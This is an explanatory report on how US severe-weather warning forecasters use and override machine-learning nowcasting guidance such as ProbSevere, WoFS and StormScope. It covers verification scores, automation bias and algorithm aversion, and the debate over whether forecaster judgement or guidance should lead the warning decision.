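# How warning forecasters use, override and over-trust machine-learning nowcasts

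## The warning decision, learned nowcasts and what reliance means

Nowcasting is weather forecasting for the next few hours, at the scale of single storms, and its most urgent use is the severe-weather warning. In the United States, 122 local offices of the National Weather Service warn the public of tornadoes, flash floods, and thunderstorms with hail an inch across or gusts of 58 mph. The warning forecaster is the meteorologist on shift who decides whether to warn, for what area and for how long. Forecasters have long based that decision on radar. They now also have machine-learning models. Some estimate the chance that a storm will turn severe within the hour, and others predict the radar image ten, thirty or ninety minutes ahead. Meteorologists use the term guidance for any output from a model or tool that they may consult before deciding. Guidance is often good but occasionally badly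 wrong, and forecasters have only minutes to judge whether to trust it.

### One warning, step by step

*The I-SPIDA Warning Workflow* (2026), a National Weather Service training guide, divides warning work into six stages. The forecaster identifies the hazards the day's atmosphere could support, scans the storms in the sector, picks the most urgent, interrogates it, decides, and acts.

Interrogation starts when a new radar scan arrives, which happens every few minutes. The forecaster switches between two images of the storm. Reflectivity, measured in dBZ, shows how much of the radar pulse comes back from rain and hail: 40 dBZ means moderate to heavy rain, and 55 dBZ means very heavy rain or hail. Velocity shows how fast the rain is moving toward or away from the radar. A patch of strong outbound motion right beside a patch of strong inbound motion means the storm is rotating. To calculate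 the rotational velocity, the forecaster adds the two speeds and halves the total, so 96 knots outbound next to 49 knots inbound gives about 73 knots. Under the guide, a tornado warning is likely necessary from 30 knots, provided that the Significant Tornado Parameter, an index of the surrounding air, is above zero.

The guide tells forecasters to weigh these thresholds with other information and their own "professional judgement/experience" rather than treat them as a rule. It also lists ways the numbers can be misleading. The link between rotation and tornadoes weakens beyond about 70 nautical miles from the radar. The index can wrongly drop to zero if the analysis makes the lowest layer of air too stable. For tornadoes in squall lines, rotational velocity measures the circulation's current strength and gives little notice of what comes next.

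Much of that judgement takes the form of a conceptual model, a mental picture of how storms of a given kind behave, which forecasters use to fill in what the radar misses. A supercell, for example, is a long-lived storm with a rotating updraft and winds that descend on its rear flank. Radar does not always show those winds well, even when they are severe, so *Storm-Based Warning Fundamentals*, a National Weather Service course for new warning forecasters, teaches them to leave room for the winds in a supercell warning. The National Weather Service office in Lincoln says on its website that no single product works for every warning decision, so forecasters use a conceptual model and past experience to choose which radar products to examine.

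The forecaster next considers reports from trained spotters and any guidance on the screen, then decides whether to warn. The course teaches forecasters to finish the analysis before they start drawing, because the drawing should take less than two minutes. The forecaster picks the type of warning, checks its duration (usually 30 minutes for a tornado and 45 for a severe thunderstorm), drags a marker onto the storm and steps back a few frames to set the storm's motion. The software extends that motion in a straight line and draws a polygon. This polygon is a first guess, a machine-generated value or outline that the forecaster may accept or change. According to the course, it will "inevitably" need at least minor adjustment, and new forecasters often lose the most time adjusting it. The forecaster then selects the hail size and wind speed, reads the text, sends the warning and logs it.

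So forecasters have been correcting a machine's first guess all along, but the older software didn't assess whether a storm was dangerous. Forecasters usually make that judgment only once radar or satellite shows a threat that is imminent or already under way, according to NOAA's *NWS launches Warn-on-Forecast System Demonstration Project*. Researchers have long wanted to make it earlier. The goal of replacing "warn-on-detection" with warnings based on a forecast of the storm dates to 2009, according to *Warn-on-Forecast System* (2024).

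### How to score a warning

Whether guidance improves warnings depends on the score used to judge them. The invented counts below are for an office that sees 100 tornadoes over some years and, for simplicity, issues at most one warning for each.

| | Tornado | No tornado |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 72 hits | 176 false alarms |
| No warning | 28 misses | (not counted) |

The probability of detection is the share of tornadoes that had a warning, here 72 out of 100, or 72%. The false alarm ratio is the share of warnings not followed by a tornado, here 176 out of 248, or 71%. Research papers often give its complement, the success ratio, which is 29% here. They also use the critical success index, which is the number of hits divided by the total number of hits, misses and false alarms, here 26%.

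The invented office exactly meets the national goals for tornado warnings, which are detection of at least 72% and a false alarm ratio of at most 71%. At a ratio of 71%, more than two warnings in three are false alarms. The Commerce Department's inspector general commissioned an outside review of the National Weather Service's actual performance. *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service* (Bewley, Brinson and colleagues, 2025) found that since fiscal year 2011 the agency had met its false-alarm goal in nine of twelve years and had consistently missed its goals for detection and lead time.

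Those results are connected because a forecaster who demands stronger evidence before warning will raise fewer false alarms and miss more tornadoes. Bewley and colleagues cite research suggesting that forecasters did this after the tornadoes of spring 2011, including the one that struck Joplin, Missouri. A tool, or a forecaster's correction of a tool, can therefore improve one score by worsening another, so a study that reports only one of them has not shown an overall improvement.

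Lead time is the interval between the warning and the hazard. A tornado's official lead time can be positive even when the warning comes after touchdown, because since fiscal year 2008 the Weather Service has divided each track into one-minute segments and averaged their lead times. In December 2022, a tornado near Dallas was on the ground for 16 minutes, and the warning came seven minutes after it touched down. People at the start of its path had no notice, but places further along did, so the official lead time was 2.65 minutes.

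### How a learned nowcast works

The older way to nowcast rain is to measure how the echoes moved across the last few radar images and extend that motion forward. This works for a while, but it cannot predict new storms and handles growth and decay poorly.

A learned nowcast comes from a model trained on past radar, satellite or other weather data. *Skillful Precipitation Nowcasting using Deep Generative Models of Radar* (Ravuri, Lenc and colleagues, 2021) describes a model for the United Kingdom that takes four radar images, covering the previous 20 minutes, and produces 18 more, covering the next 90. The model learns from thousands of stretches of old radar data, without anyone programming in the physics of rain. During training, it predicts how each stretch continues, and its internal numbers are adjusted according to how far the prediction was from what happened. Once trained, it produces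 a forecast in about a second.

A nowcasting model's forecasts depend on how its training penalises errors. The obvious choice, penalising the difference from the observed rain at each point on the map, produces blur. Suppose a storm is equally likely to pass over a town, bringing 40 millimetres an hour, or to miss it and bring none. If the penalty is the square of the error, a forecast of 40 has a penalty of zero half the time and 1,600 the other half, or 800 on average. A forecast of 20 has a penalty of 400 every time. The model therefore learns to forecast 20, an amount that will not fall in either case. Across a whole map, this turns the violent cores of storms into broad, moderate rain. Ravuri and colleagues measured the effect in a U-Net, a widely used network of this type. Its input had a resolution of one kilometre, but its forecasts held no more detail than radar data averaged over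 8-kilometre squares at 30 minutes ahead, and 32-kilometre squares at 90 minutes. This is among the worst errors for a warning forecaster, because the heavy core is the part that kills people.

Generative models avoid the blur because each run uses new random numbers to produce one complete possible future rather than an average. The storm may be over the town in one run and to the side of it in another, but it is at full strength in both. Many runs make an ensemble, and the share of runs in which the town floods serves as a probability. To keep the images sharp, Ravuri and colleagues trained their model against two other networks that were trained to distinguish real radar from generated radar, one using single frames and the other using sequences. With this training alone, the model was about as accurate as assuming that the current radar picture would not change. It located rain well only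 after the researchers added a separate penalty for error at each grid point.

Realism and accuracy come from different parts of the training, so a nowcast can look very realistic and still be inaccurate. Met Office forecasters who ranked nowcasts blind strongly preferred the sharp ones, and in that comparison the preference was justified. But a forecaster can't tell from sharpness alone whether the storm is in the right place. A single sharp frame looks like an observation and lacks the blur that would suggest uncertainty. *Nowcast3D for effective precipitation nowcasting* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2025) compares several models on the storm that hit Beijing on 28 July 2025, which led to 32 reported deaths. NowcastNet, a leading generative system, kept the echoes intense and crisp but put them in the wrong place and missed how the dangerous eastern cell developed. The comparison comes from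 the developers of a rival model, who chose the case.

In principle, an ensemble fixes this because its runs should differ when the outcome is uncertain, but they do not always differ enough. *Probabilistic Precipitation Nowcasting with Rectified Flow Transformers* (2026) reports that one popular design, which feeds a single best-guess forecast into a generative model, locates rain better but produces overconfident predictions.

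Current learned nowcasts are much better than the 2021 generation. StormScope, which Pathak, Abbas and colleagues (2026) trained on US radar, satellite and lightning data and describe in *Skillful Thunderstorm Forecasts Learned Directly from Observations*, caught 75% of echoes of at least 40 dBZ half an hour ahead and 50% two hours ahead. The leading physical model caught 47% and 34%, with more false alarms. These scores cover 929 forecasts from the 2025 storm season and are calculated over squares 33 kilometres wide, which allows for some error in location. Two hours ahead, both systems caught about one in ten or fewer of the most intense echoes. StormScope also doesn't directly predict hail size or wind speed, so a forecaster has to interpret its predicted radar to judge the hazard, just as they would with current radar.

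These models' forecasts, whether blurred or sharp, come without reasons. A colleague who expects a storm to weaken can point to the cold air undercutting it, and the forecaster can check. A neural network produces frames through millions of multiplications, none of which corresponds to cold air. Some developers try to make their models partly interpretable. Chen and colleagues call theirs "gray-box" because it computes separate fields for the movement, spreading and growth of echoes, which a meteorologist can inspect. The fields show what the model predicts each part of the storm will do, but they do not show why it makes that prediction.

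### ProbSevere and the Warn-on-Forecast System

Much of the research on how forecasters use guidance concerns two American systems, ProbSevere and WoFS. They work quite differently, and each has changed over the years, so a finding about either one means little unless the version is given.

ProbSevere identifies and tracks each storm on radar and satellite, and gives the probability that it will produce severe weather in the next hour. The forecaster sees a coloured contour around the storm, with a second contour for tornadoes. Hovering the mouse over a storm brings up the probabilities and the measurements behind them, according to the *ProbSevere Quick Guide* (2025) from CIMSS, the University of Wisconsin institute that develops ProbSevere with NOAA.

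Versions 1 and 2 were statistical. *NOAA ProbSevere v2.0* (Cintineo, Pavolonis and colleagues, 2020) describes a naive Bayesian classifier, which starts with how often storms produce the hazard and then adjusts for each measurement in turn. As an invented example, suppose one storm in 25 produces large hail, so the odds start at 1 to 24. If a storm's radar signature is eight times as common among hail-producing storms as among others, and its lightning rate three times as common, multiplying gives odds of 24 to 24, a probability of 50%. The calculation is easy to follow, but it is "naive" because it treats the measurements as independent, when a strong updraft drives both the radar signature and the lightning. Too many overlapping measurements count the same evidence twice and push the probabilities toward the extremes.

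Version 3, which became operational in August 2025 according to CIMSS's *ProbSevere v3*, uses a machine-learning method called gradient-boosted decision trees. The first tree makes a rough prediction through a series of yes-or-no splits, each later tree learns to correct the remaining error, and the model adds up their outputs. Trees cope well with overlapping measurements. In *ProbSevere*, a set of slides for forecasters, Cintineo, Pavolonis and Sieglaff (2022) listed better calibration among the gains and "More of a 'black box'" among the drawbacks. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the event occurs, so about three in ten storms marked 30% should turn out severe. The model is more of a black box because forecasters can no longer follow its arithmetic.

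The Warn-on-Forecast System (WoFS) is a physical model that solves equations for the motion and moisture of the air on a 3-kilometre grid. It covers an area 900 kilometres square, which forecasters can have placed where storms threaten. *Developing Machine Learning-Based Watch-to-Warning Severe Weather Guidance* (Flora, Varga and colleagues, 2026) describes how WoFS takes in radar and satellite data every 15 minutes and runs 18 forecasts from slightly different starting points, up to six hours ahead. If 9 of the 18 develop strong rotation near a town, the raw probability of strong rotation there is 50%. This is not the probability of a tornado, and the raw figures are not calibrated. WoFS is slower than a learned nowcast because it needs more than 15 minutes to take in the data and produce a forecast. NOAA's *Warn-on-Forecast Project* set out a demonstration phase with real-time experimental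 guidance until September 2026, aimed at the gap between the severe-weather watch, which comes hours ahead, and the warning.

Machine learning is used in WoFS in two ways. Flora and colleagues train models that convert WoFS's physical forecasts into probabilities of severe weather. *Exploring the Usefulness of Machine Learning Severe Weather Guidance in the Warn-on-Forecast* reports that forecasters were shown an earlier product of this kind, WoFS-ML-Severe, in 2022. The second use is WoFSCast, a model trained to imitate the physical model itself.

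### Trust, reliance and their failures

In this report, trust means a forecaster's belief that guidance will help with the task. Reliance means acting on the guidance, whether or not the forecaster claims to trust it. A forecaster watching six storms may think little of ProbSevere and still use its colours to decide which storm to examine first. Another may praise it in a survey and then issue warnings based on radar velocity alone. Questionnaires measure trust and warning logs measure reliance, so neither can substitute for the other.

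A forecaster overrides guidance by changing or rejecting it. For example, a forecaster might stretch the software's polygon to the right because supercells tend to turn that way, or issue a tornado warning for a storm that ProbSevere gives a 5% probability.

Appropriate reliance means following guidance when it is right and departing from it when it is wrong. ProbSevere often gives low probabilities to shallow storms and to storms with little lightning, according to its quick guide. A forecaster who knows this and warns on a shallow, rotating storm despite a low probability is relying on the tool appropriately. A forecaster who cannot measure the rotation in a distant storm and decides to warn because of a high probability is also relying on it appropriately if the probability turns out to be right. This definition is hard to apply to a single storm because one outcome rarely shows whether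 a probability was right. If a storm given a 30% probability produces nothing, that does not make the guidance wrong. To judge reliance, researchers need many storms, or an experiment in which they know beforehand where the guidance is faulty.

Automation bias is relying too much on automation, and it takes two forms. In an error of commission, the forecaster follows wrong advice. For example, ProbSevere can lose track of individual storms within a squall line, which distorts its probabilities. A forecaster makes this error by issuing a warning when the probability jumps, even though the velocity data don't support one. In an error of omission, the forecaster misses a danger because the automation did not flag it. For example, ProbSevere may keep showing a low probability for a shallow storm, and nobody opens the velocity data until a spotter calls. Omissions are harder to study because they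 leave no action to record.

Forecasters show bias when they follow guidance despite having contrary evidence available that they did not look at or gave too little weight. A bad outcome alone does not prove bias, because a forecaster may have been right to follow generally good guidance that turned out to be wrong.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite failure, in which people reject an algorithm's advice even where it does better than their own judgement. For example, a forecaster might issue one embarrassing false alarm on a high ProbSevere value and then ignore the tool for the rest of the season, though its record on that office's storms is better than the forecaster's own. This can look like healthy scepticism, and an observer can tell the difference only by comparing the forecaster's scores with the tool's.

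When the forecaster's radar reading and the guidance agree, it matters little which one leads. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because both rely on much the same radar data, which ProbSevere receives in coarser form. The choice matters when they disagree with minutes left to warn, as when velocity shows rotation tightening but the guidance stays low, or the radar looks harmless but the guidance has climbed to 70%. One view is that the forecaster's own analysis should carry the decision, with guidance as a check on it. Another is that the guidance should set the default and forecasters should change it rarely, because their changes may do more harm than good. A third view, with roots in engineering research on levels of automation, is that control should pass back and forth depending on the kind of storm, the workload and the past record of each.

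## The view that the forecaster's own radar analysis should lead

Forecasters who hold this view want to use the guidance as a "safety net". The forecaster works through the radar images storm by storm and reaches a decision. Meanwhile, an algorithm scans every storm in range, and if it flags one that the forecaster has passed over, the forecaster goes back to the radar. The forecaster bases the warning decision on the radar analysis, whether or not the algorithm has flagged the storm. Karstens, Correia and colleagues (2018) wanted to give automation a larger part, but in *Development of a Human–Machine Mix for Forecasting Severe Convective Events* they described this as its traditional role in National Weather Service warning operations. They added that forecasters return to the radar "when time permits".

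Karstens and colleagues took that description from a 2002 article by David Andra, Elizabeth Quoetone and William Bunting about the Oklahoma tornado outbreak of 3 May 1999, which is still the best case for letting the forecaster lead.

### The Norman office on 3 May 1999

Fifty-nine tornadoes struck the area served by the Norman forecast office in ten hours. That afternoon's forecasts had mentioned large hail and isolated tornadoes. *Exploring Impacts of Rapid-Scan Radar Data on NWS Warning Decisions* (Heinselman, LaDue and Lazrus, 2012) summarises five things that Andra and colleagues identified as shaping the office's warnings: scientifically based conceptual models, a focus on Doppler radar and reports from the ground, efficient use of workstations and software, a proactive strategy, and expertise. Technology mattered because it got data to the forecaster quickly.

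In the conference paper *Warning Decision Making Process During the 3 May 1999 Tornado Outbreak*, the same three meteorologists, Quoetone, Andra and Bunting, wrote that forecasters mostly read reflectivity and storm-relative velocity, which is the wind inside a storm after subtracting the storm's own motion. As a safety net, two algorithms searched the radar data for tornadoes and for mesocyclones, the broader rotation that sometimes precedes them. One staff member did nothing but solicit, collect and sort spotter reports.

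As the night's most notorious tornado moved into a populated area, the staff expected the usual flood of phone calls but received none. Someone checked the phones and found them unusable because people all over the country were calling to ask about relatives. Without that check, which no radar algorithm could have made, the office might have concluded that the tornado had lifted and downgraded the warning or softened its wording.

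Quoetone and colleagues also describe how a supercell that produces tornadoes in cycles looks like a dying storm during its collapse phase, when a tornado is most likely. The storm's top drops, its reflectivity loses structure and its mesocyclone shrinks. A forecaster with the right conceptual model keeps the warning up. This is a good argument for knowing how storms work but a weaker one for trusting forecasters, because the paper's examples are warnings that forecasters cancelled or let expire shortly before a tornado hit a town.

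The Norman account comes from insiders, since Quoetone and Andra had helped to write the warning method it describes. It shows that forecaster-led warning can work on an extraordinary day. One outbreak can't show whether another approach would have worked better, and nobody has replayed the outbreak with algorithms leading the warning decisions.

### Snellman and the need for practice

Norman's forecasters could read radar under pressure because they read it all the time. The fear that guidance will end such practice predates the radars they used. In January 1977 Leonard Snellman, chief of scientific services for the Weather Service's Western Region, gave a talk about computer models and Model Output Statistics (MOS), which turns the models' output into local forecasts using statistics from past cases. Snellman (1977), in *Operational Forecasting Using Automated Guidance*, described a forecaster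 who comes to work, accepts the guidance, puts it into words and goes home without using any meteorological knowledge. He called this "meteorological cancer" because it spread slowly. He said that expecting such a forecaster to perform in a crisis was like expecting an athlete to win pressure games without ever practising.

In December 1975 Snellman's region began ranking its offices by how much their rain probabilities improved on MOS, and its forecasts that winter were the best it had issued. In a separate comparison at 16 airports from March to September 1976, forecasters correctly predicted 28% of the occasions when cloud ceilings fell below 1,000 feet, against 11% for MOS. The official scoring system rated the two about equal, which Snellman considered a fault in the scoring. He had weaker evidence for the cancer he described. He thought a slight decline in Chicago's forecast scores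 might be a symptom, but said he needed more information to be confident.

Those forecasts extended up to about 40 hours ahead. The managers whom Snellman opposed wanted forecasters to handle only the first few hours and leave the rest to the machine. Machine-learning nowcasts now cover those first hours too, which makes his worry more pressing, but his figures don't measure how well forecasters read radar.

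Brooks, Fritsch and Doswell (1996), in *The Future of Weather Forecasting*, accepted far more automation than Snellman did. They would have let machines produce everyday temperature and rain forecasts and kept people for rare, dangerous weather and for days when the models fail badly. But such days come too rarely to practise on. Automated temperature forecasts were within 10°F about 98% of the time, so an office responsible for one site would see a bigger miss about once in 50 days. With 35 sites, the chance of no big miss on a given day is 0.98^35, or about 49%, so forecasters would have roughly an even chance of having something to fix. Because errors cluster, an office would actually need more than 35 sites to reach those odds. Brooks and colleagues therefore wanted about ten large forecast offices instead of the hundred or so then planned.

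Both sides of this argument compare forecasters to airline pilots. *The Future of Humans in an Increasingly Automated Forecast Process*, by Stuart, Market and colleagues, describes a proposal from a 2004 forum of meteorologists that the forecaster of the future be a manager who steps in at critical moments, like the pilot of a large aircraft that mostly flies itself. Mike Smith Enterprises Blog's *A Posting For Meteorologists* (2024) draws the opposite lesson from the 2013 crash of Asiana Flight 214, which it blames on a pilot who had never tried to land a Boeing 777 by hand. Neither analogy is evidence of whether warning forecasters lose their skill, or how fast. There is some direct evidence from Canada. Patrick McCarthy, who co-founded an experiment there called Project Phoenix, reports in *Minding the Weather*, a review of a book on expert forecasters, that the experiment found dependence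 on models was harming forecasters' performance.

### The argument in four steps

Put together, the case for the forecaster's own analysis runs roughly as follows:

1. The most dangerous storms are rare, so a model has few of them to learn from.
2. The forecaster has information about the storm and the place that the model never receives.
3. Automated detections have been wrong often enough that someone must check them.
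4. A person answers for the warning, so that person's judgement should decide it.

The point about rare storms was true of early systems. Developers first trained one neural network for tornadoes on a small set of cases, then on 43 storm days and then on 83, according to *A Neural Network for Detecting and Diagnosing Tornadic Circulations*. Archives are now much larger, but the concern remains. Schumacher and Hill (2022), who build machine-learning guidance themselves, wrote in *AI and machine learning are improving weather forecasts* that its performance in highly unusual or unprecedented weather was unclear. They also warned that places with few observations might miss out on the improvements. Slides from the Met Office (2025) give an older example of misplaced faith in a model. By one model's estimate, the 1999 flash flood that destroyed towns in Vargas, Venezuela, was a once in 17.6 million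 years event.

It is less certain that thin training data explains today's failures. StormScope misses most of the most intense echoes two hours ahead, which could be because such echoes are rare in its training data. But the physical model it was tested against also misses most of them, and that model doesn't learn from past storms, so these echoes may simply be very hard to predict. Learned models can also sometimes predict extreme weather. Schumacher and Hill's own system highlighted the corridor of flooding from the remnants of Hurricane Ida in 2021 more than 24 hours ahead.

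Forecasters have limited data on rare storms too, since none of them has worked as many violent tornadoes as a national archive contains. The usual reply is that a forecaster understands the physics and can reason about a storm unlike any they have seen. This seems right to meteorologists, and the collapsing supercell shows how it might work, but it rests more on professional judgement than on any measured advantage. An older version of the reply, in the National Severe Storms Laboratory essay *The Possible Future Role of Humans in Weather Forecasting*, is weaker now because it relied on human skill at pattern recognition, which is what neural networks now do best.

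The claim about extra information has firmer support. ProbSevere's inputs include no spotter reports. At Norman, live television pictures made the staff almost certain of the coming disaster, and at 6:57 p.m. they issued a statement headed "tornado emergency", a phrase residents had never seen. But the pictures also made it a constant struggle to concentrate on the other storms, and no one has quantified the net benefit. The argument supports letting the forecaster make the final decision, which they can do even if they look at the guidance first.

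Karstens and colleagues, citing the 3 May article, list false detections among the reasons that forecasters distrust algorithms. The tools in that article were 1990s programs that applied set procedures to radar data. Their record is a reason to check ProbSevere version 3, but it doesn't show how often version 3 is wrong. Forecasters also issue many false alarms.

Some evidence from the 1990s also supports the other side. Johnson (1999), writing in the newsletter of the laboratory that developed the Warning Decision Support System, reported that average lead time for tornado warnings rose from 9 to 17 minutes in offices that had used the system for at least two years. Forecasters at Norman had the same system on 3 May and used it for supporting evidence. The improvement may partly reflect two more years of experience, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that algorithms mostly hinder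 forecasters.

### Who answers for the warning

The argument from accountability is about values, so no verification score can confirm or refute it. *The Role of Expert Warning Forecasters* (Quoetone, Ferree and colleagues) starts from the suggestion that issuing a warning is "a social act, and not just a scientific decision". Forecasters who issue warnings are asking people to leave their homes or crowd into a shelter, and those people may reasonably want someone who can explain the request. A forecaster who missed a tornado can show the town what the velocity data looked like. Telling the town that the model gave a 5% chance is a poor answer, even if following the model was sensible.

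Stuart and colleagues report that meteorologists at the 2004 forum agreed that a good forecaster accepts accountability for mistakes. But accountability may not push forecasters toward their own analysis. Snellman noticed that forecasters who departed from guidance usually drew criticism when they were wrong but seldom drew praise when they were right. Under those incentives, the safest course for a forecaster accountable for the warning is to follow the machine. Accountability therefore supports keeping a person in charge of the decision, but the case for letting that person's radar analysis lead also requires showing that the analysis is good.

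### How good is the forecaster's analysis?

In 1996 Brooks and colleagues knew of no studies that showed what skills good forecasters have in common. Researchers have since filled part of the gap. The consultancy Klein Associates interviewed seven warning forecasters, six of them highly experienced senior staff. According to Heinselman and colleagues, these experts settled early on the day's main problem, kept checking the data against their expectations, and knew the strengths and limits of their technology. Robert Hoffman and others, in a book that McCarthy reviews, add that expert forecasters remember many past cases, including failures.

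These accounts describe the best forecasters. *Facilitating the Self-Directed Learning Efforts of Professional Meteorologists* (LaDue and Cohen, 2018) cites an earlier study of military forecasters in which only two participants had reached the highest level of expertise. Both had considerable experience, but LaDue and Cohen add that experience is not enough unless forecasters reflect on it. An office has to staff every shift, so the forecaster on duty when storms arrive may not have the expertise the argument depends on.

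Doswell's 2004 article on human weather forecasting treats the forecaster as someone who decides under uncertainty using heuristics, mental shortcuts that are fast and often work well but can mislead. Klein and Daniel Kahneman, who came from rival schools of thought about expert intuition, agreed in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* that the quality of intuition depends on how predictable the environment is and on the person's opportunity to learn it. By that test, a forecaster in Oklahoma should have better intuitions about supercells than one who sees a supercell every few years. Feedback is patchy everywhere, though, because hail that falls on empty land at night may go unreported.

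Forecasters who see the same radar images can read them differently. In 2010 Heinselman and colleagues gave six pairs of forecasters a displaced real-time case, a past event replayed as if it were happening now, in which one storm produced a brief tornado. Three pairs received radar updates at roughly the normal rate, every four and a half minutes. One of them warned 4.6 minutes before the tornado, and the other two gave no lead time. The other three pairs received updates every 43 seconds, and one of them also issued a tornado warning for a second storm, which produced no tornado. The researchers traced the differences partly to experience and conceptual models, and partly to how willing each pair was to risk missing a tornado. This was one case with 12 forecasters, and warning forecasters don't usually work in pairs. Still, letting the forecaster's own analysis lead can produce quite different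 warnings depending on who the forecaster is.

### When there are too many storms

The main objection to this view is that close analysis takes time. Karstens and colleagues point out that when storms are severe, widespread or changing quickly, forecasters may have little or no opportunity to keep it up. A safety net that sends them back to the radar then gives them more to analyse when they have the least time.

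The Norman office divided the work by splitting its area into sectors, and at times forecasters at four workstations issued warnings. Over the ten hours they sent 154 warnings and updates, an average of one every 3.9 minutes. Split evenly among four people, that would be about one each every 15 minutes, which leaves time to examine a storm properly, although the pace must have been much faster during the busiest periods. Two or three staff shared the job of overseeing the whole event and reassigning sectors.

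This work requires enough staff. Besides the forecasters issuing warnings, the Norman office needed someone to handle spotter reports and someone to monitor the automated radio broadcasts, which sometimes missed a warning. Brooks and colleagues proposed staffing offices like fire stations, with about ten meteorologists on duty who would train and do support work until an emergency came. The Weather Service instead spreads its forecasters across many local offices, and a small night shift surprised by a line of storms doesn't have enough people to split the work four ways.

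Forecasters in that position must decide which storms to leave for later. If they use ProbSevere's colours to choose, they are letting the guidance lead an important part of their work, even if they base every warning decision on the radar.

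## The view that guidance should set the default and overrides should be rare

A forecaster who uses ProbSevere to decide which storms can wait has already made guidance the default for those storms, because its ranking stands until something draws attention to them. Supporters of more automation would treat the warning itself the same way. The forecaster would start from the machine's first guess and change it only for a specific reason, such as a storm too shallow for ProbSevere to rate properly, rather than a feeling that 40% looks a bit high.

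### Why an unexplained change adds error

The case for rare overrides starts with how a forecaster's changes affect the squared error. Suppose guidance predicts 30 millimetres of rain for a town and 40 fall, so the forecast needed a correction, c, of +10. If the forecaster changes the forecast by a, the remaining error is c − a, and its square is c² − 2ac + a². Over many forecasts, the changes reduce the average squared error only if twice the average of ac is larger than the average of a². If the changes average zero and are unrelated to the guidance's mistakes, the average of ac is zero, and the changes increase the average squared error by the average of a².

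Even a forecaster with some insight can make the guidance less accurate by changing it too much. Changes as large as the guidance's typical error help only if their correlation with the needed corrections is above 0.5. Changes half that size need a correlation above 0.25.

For a yes-or-no decision where a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, overrides improve the warnings overall only if the guidance is wrong in more than half of the cases the forecaster overrides. A forecaster who knows that the guidance is wrong one time in five therefore has no reason to override it unless they can tell which cases it is likely to get wrong.

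These arguments don't justify deferring to guidance that is only as accurate as the forecaster, because averaging two equally accurate forecasts usually beats either one. If each has a mean squared error of 100 and their errors are uncorrelated, the average has a mean squared error of 50. Supporters of deference can reply that a formula would do the averaging more consistently than a tired forecaster adjusting numbers. They can also point out that the forecaster and the guidance use much the same radar data, so their errors are correlated. If the correlation is 0.8, averaging only reduces the mean squared error from 100 to 90.

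### Statistical rules against expert judgement

The idea that experts should leave a good formula alone comes from psychology. Paul Meehl, in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), reviewed about 20 studies in which clinicians and simple statistical rules predicted the same outcomes, such as whether a prisoner would reoffend. The rules roughly matched or beat the clinicians in all but one. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989), in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment*, counted nearly 100 comparisons, with the same result in virtually every one. Much of the rules' advantage comes from consistency, since an expert's answer to the same information varies with fatigue and the most recent case.

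Dawes and colleagues describe a study that resembles the forecaster's situation. Clinicians and a statistical rule used the same test results to judge whether patients had progressive brain damage. The rule was right in 83% of new cases, inexperienced clinicians in 63% and experienced ones in 58%. When clinicians also saw the rule's answer, the inexperienced group's accuracy rose to 68% and the experienced group's to 75%, so both groups would have been more accurate if they had always followed the rule.

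Meehl did allow for exceptions. A formula may predict that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday, but anyone who knows that the professor has just broken a leg should overrule it. According to Dawes and colleagues, experts find too many such exceptions. When they are free to override a rule, they make more wrong changes than right ones. Forecasters in testbeds have also made harmful changes to guidance.

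Meehl's argument applies less easily to weather than to psychiatry, because forecasters usually learn within hours or days how a forecast turned out. In the airport comparison Snellman reported, forecasters caught low cloud ceilings more than twice as often as the statistical guidance did. A fair comparison also requires the expert and the rule to have the same information, but a warning forecaster has spotter reports that ProbSevere never receives. Meehl's tradition therefore gives good reason to distrust vague adjustments, but much less reason to distrust an adjustment based on a call just received about a funnel cloud.

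In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) tested whether people reject rules that outperform them because they have seen those rules make mistakes. In the first experiment, 361 people predicted how well MBA students had performed, using information from the students' applications. Some first watched a statistical model make practice predictions and saw how each one turned out. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their bonus. About two-thirds of those who had not seen the model's results chose the model, compared with about a quarter of those who had. Seeing the model make mistakes put people off, even though human predictions had 15% to 29% more error than the model's in the three experiments that used this task.

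*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), a later paper by the same researchers, found that only about a third of participants chose a model whose predictions they could not change, but about three-quarters chose it when they could move each prediction by up to ten percentile points. Allowing small adjustments fits the case for deference, because they can be harmless even when made with little insight. An office could let forecasters move a probability by a few points freely and ask for a written reason for anything larger.

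But these participants were amateurs with a few dollars at stake, and other experiments suggest the opposite. *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that lay people gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm, while experienced professionals gave it less. Neither result shows how forecasters behave when they must decide whether to issue a warning.

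### How good recent guidance is

The psychology would matter little if the guidance were poor. The learned nowcast StormScope had a higher detection rate than WoFS without more false alarms. Half an hour ahead, 75% of the echoes it predicted at 40 dBZ or more appeared, compared with 55% for WoFS. Pathak and colleagues also compared individual forecasts over three hours, and StormScope had the better critical success index in 94% of the 918 cases they could score. For echoes of at least 55 dBZ, its index was nearly three times that of WoFS at 30 minutes and about twice at an hour. By three hours, neither had much skill at that intensity, and WoFS was slightly ahead.

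StormScope also did better than WoFS on storms that grew intense within 20 minutes of the forecast's start, probably because it uses satellite images of growing clouds. This matters for the choice between forecaster and machine because such storms may barely show on the forecaster's radar. StormScope takes about five and a half minutes to produce a two-hour forecast for the whole country. In a five-week testbed in spring 2026, forecasters rated its forecasts a median of 8 out of 10 and clearly preferred them to those of WoFSCast, the machine-learning imitation of WoFS.

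NowcastNet, the generative system that misplaced the Beijing storm, had a slightly better critical success index than StormScope for moderate and heavy rain at every lead time, but StormScope did better on the most intense echoes for the first 100 minutes. The two systems' probabilities differed more. Pathak and colleagues found NowcastNet's ensembles "dramatically overconfident" at every intensity and lead time, because the runs differed too little. StormScope's probabilities were more reliable but still too high on average, and its runs also became too similar at longer lead times. Most of the researchers work at Nvidia, which developed StormScope. They also had to score the two systems against different radar products, because one predicts reflectivity and the other rainfall.

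Guidance has also improved for the hours before a warning. In March 2026, Flora and colleagues described two WoFS-based models, one using gradient-boosted trees and the other a U-Net. Both forecast severe weather within 36 kilometres of a point, two to six hours ahead. The team trained them on 75 days from the springs of 2019 to 2023 and tested them on 33 others. Both beat a carefully calibrated baseline built from the rotating updrafts in WoFS, mainly at probabilities above 40%. The tree-based version now runs quasi-operationally.

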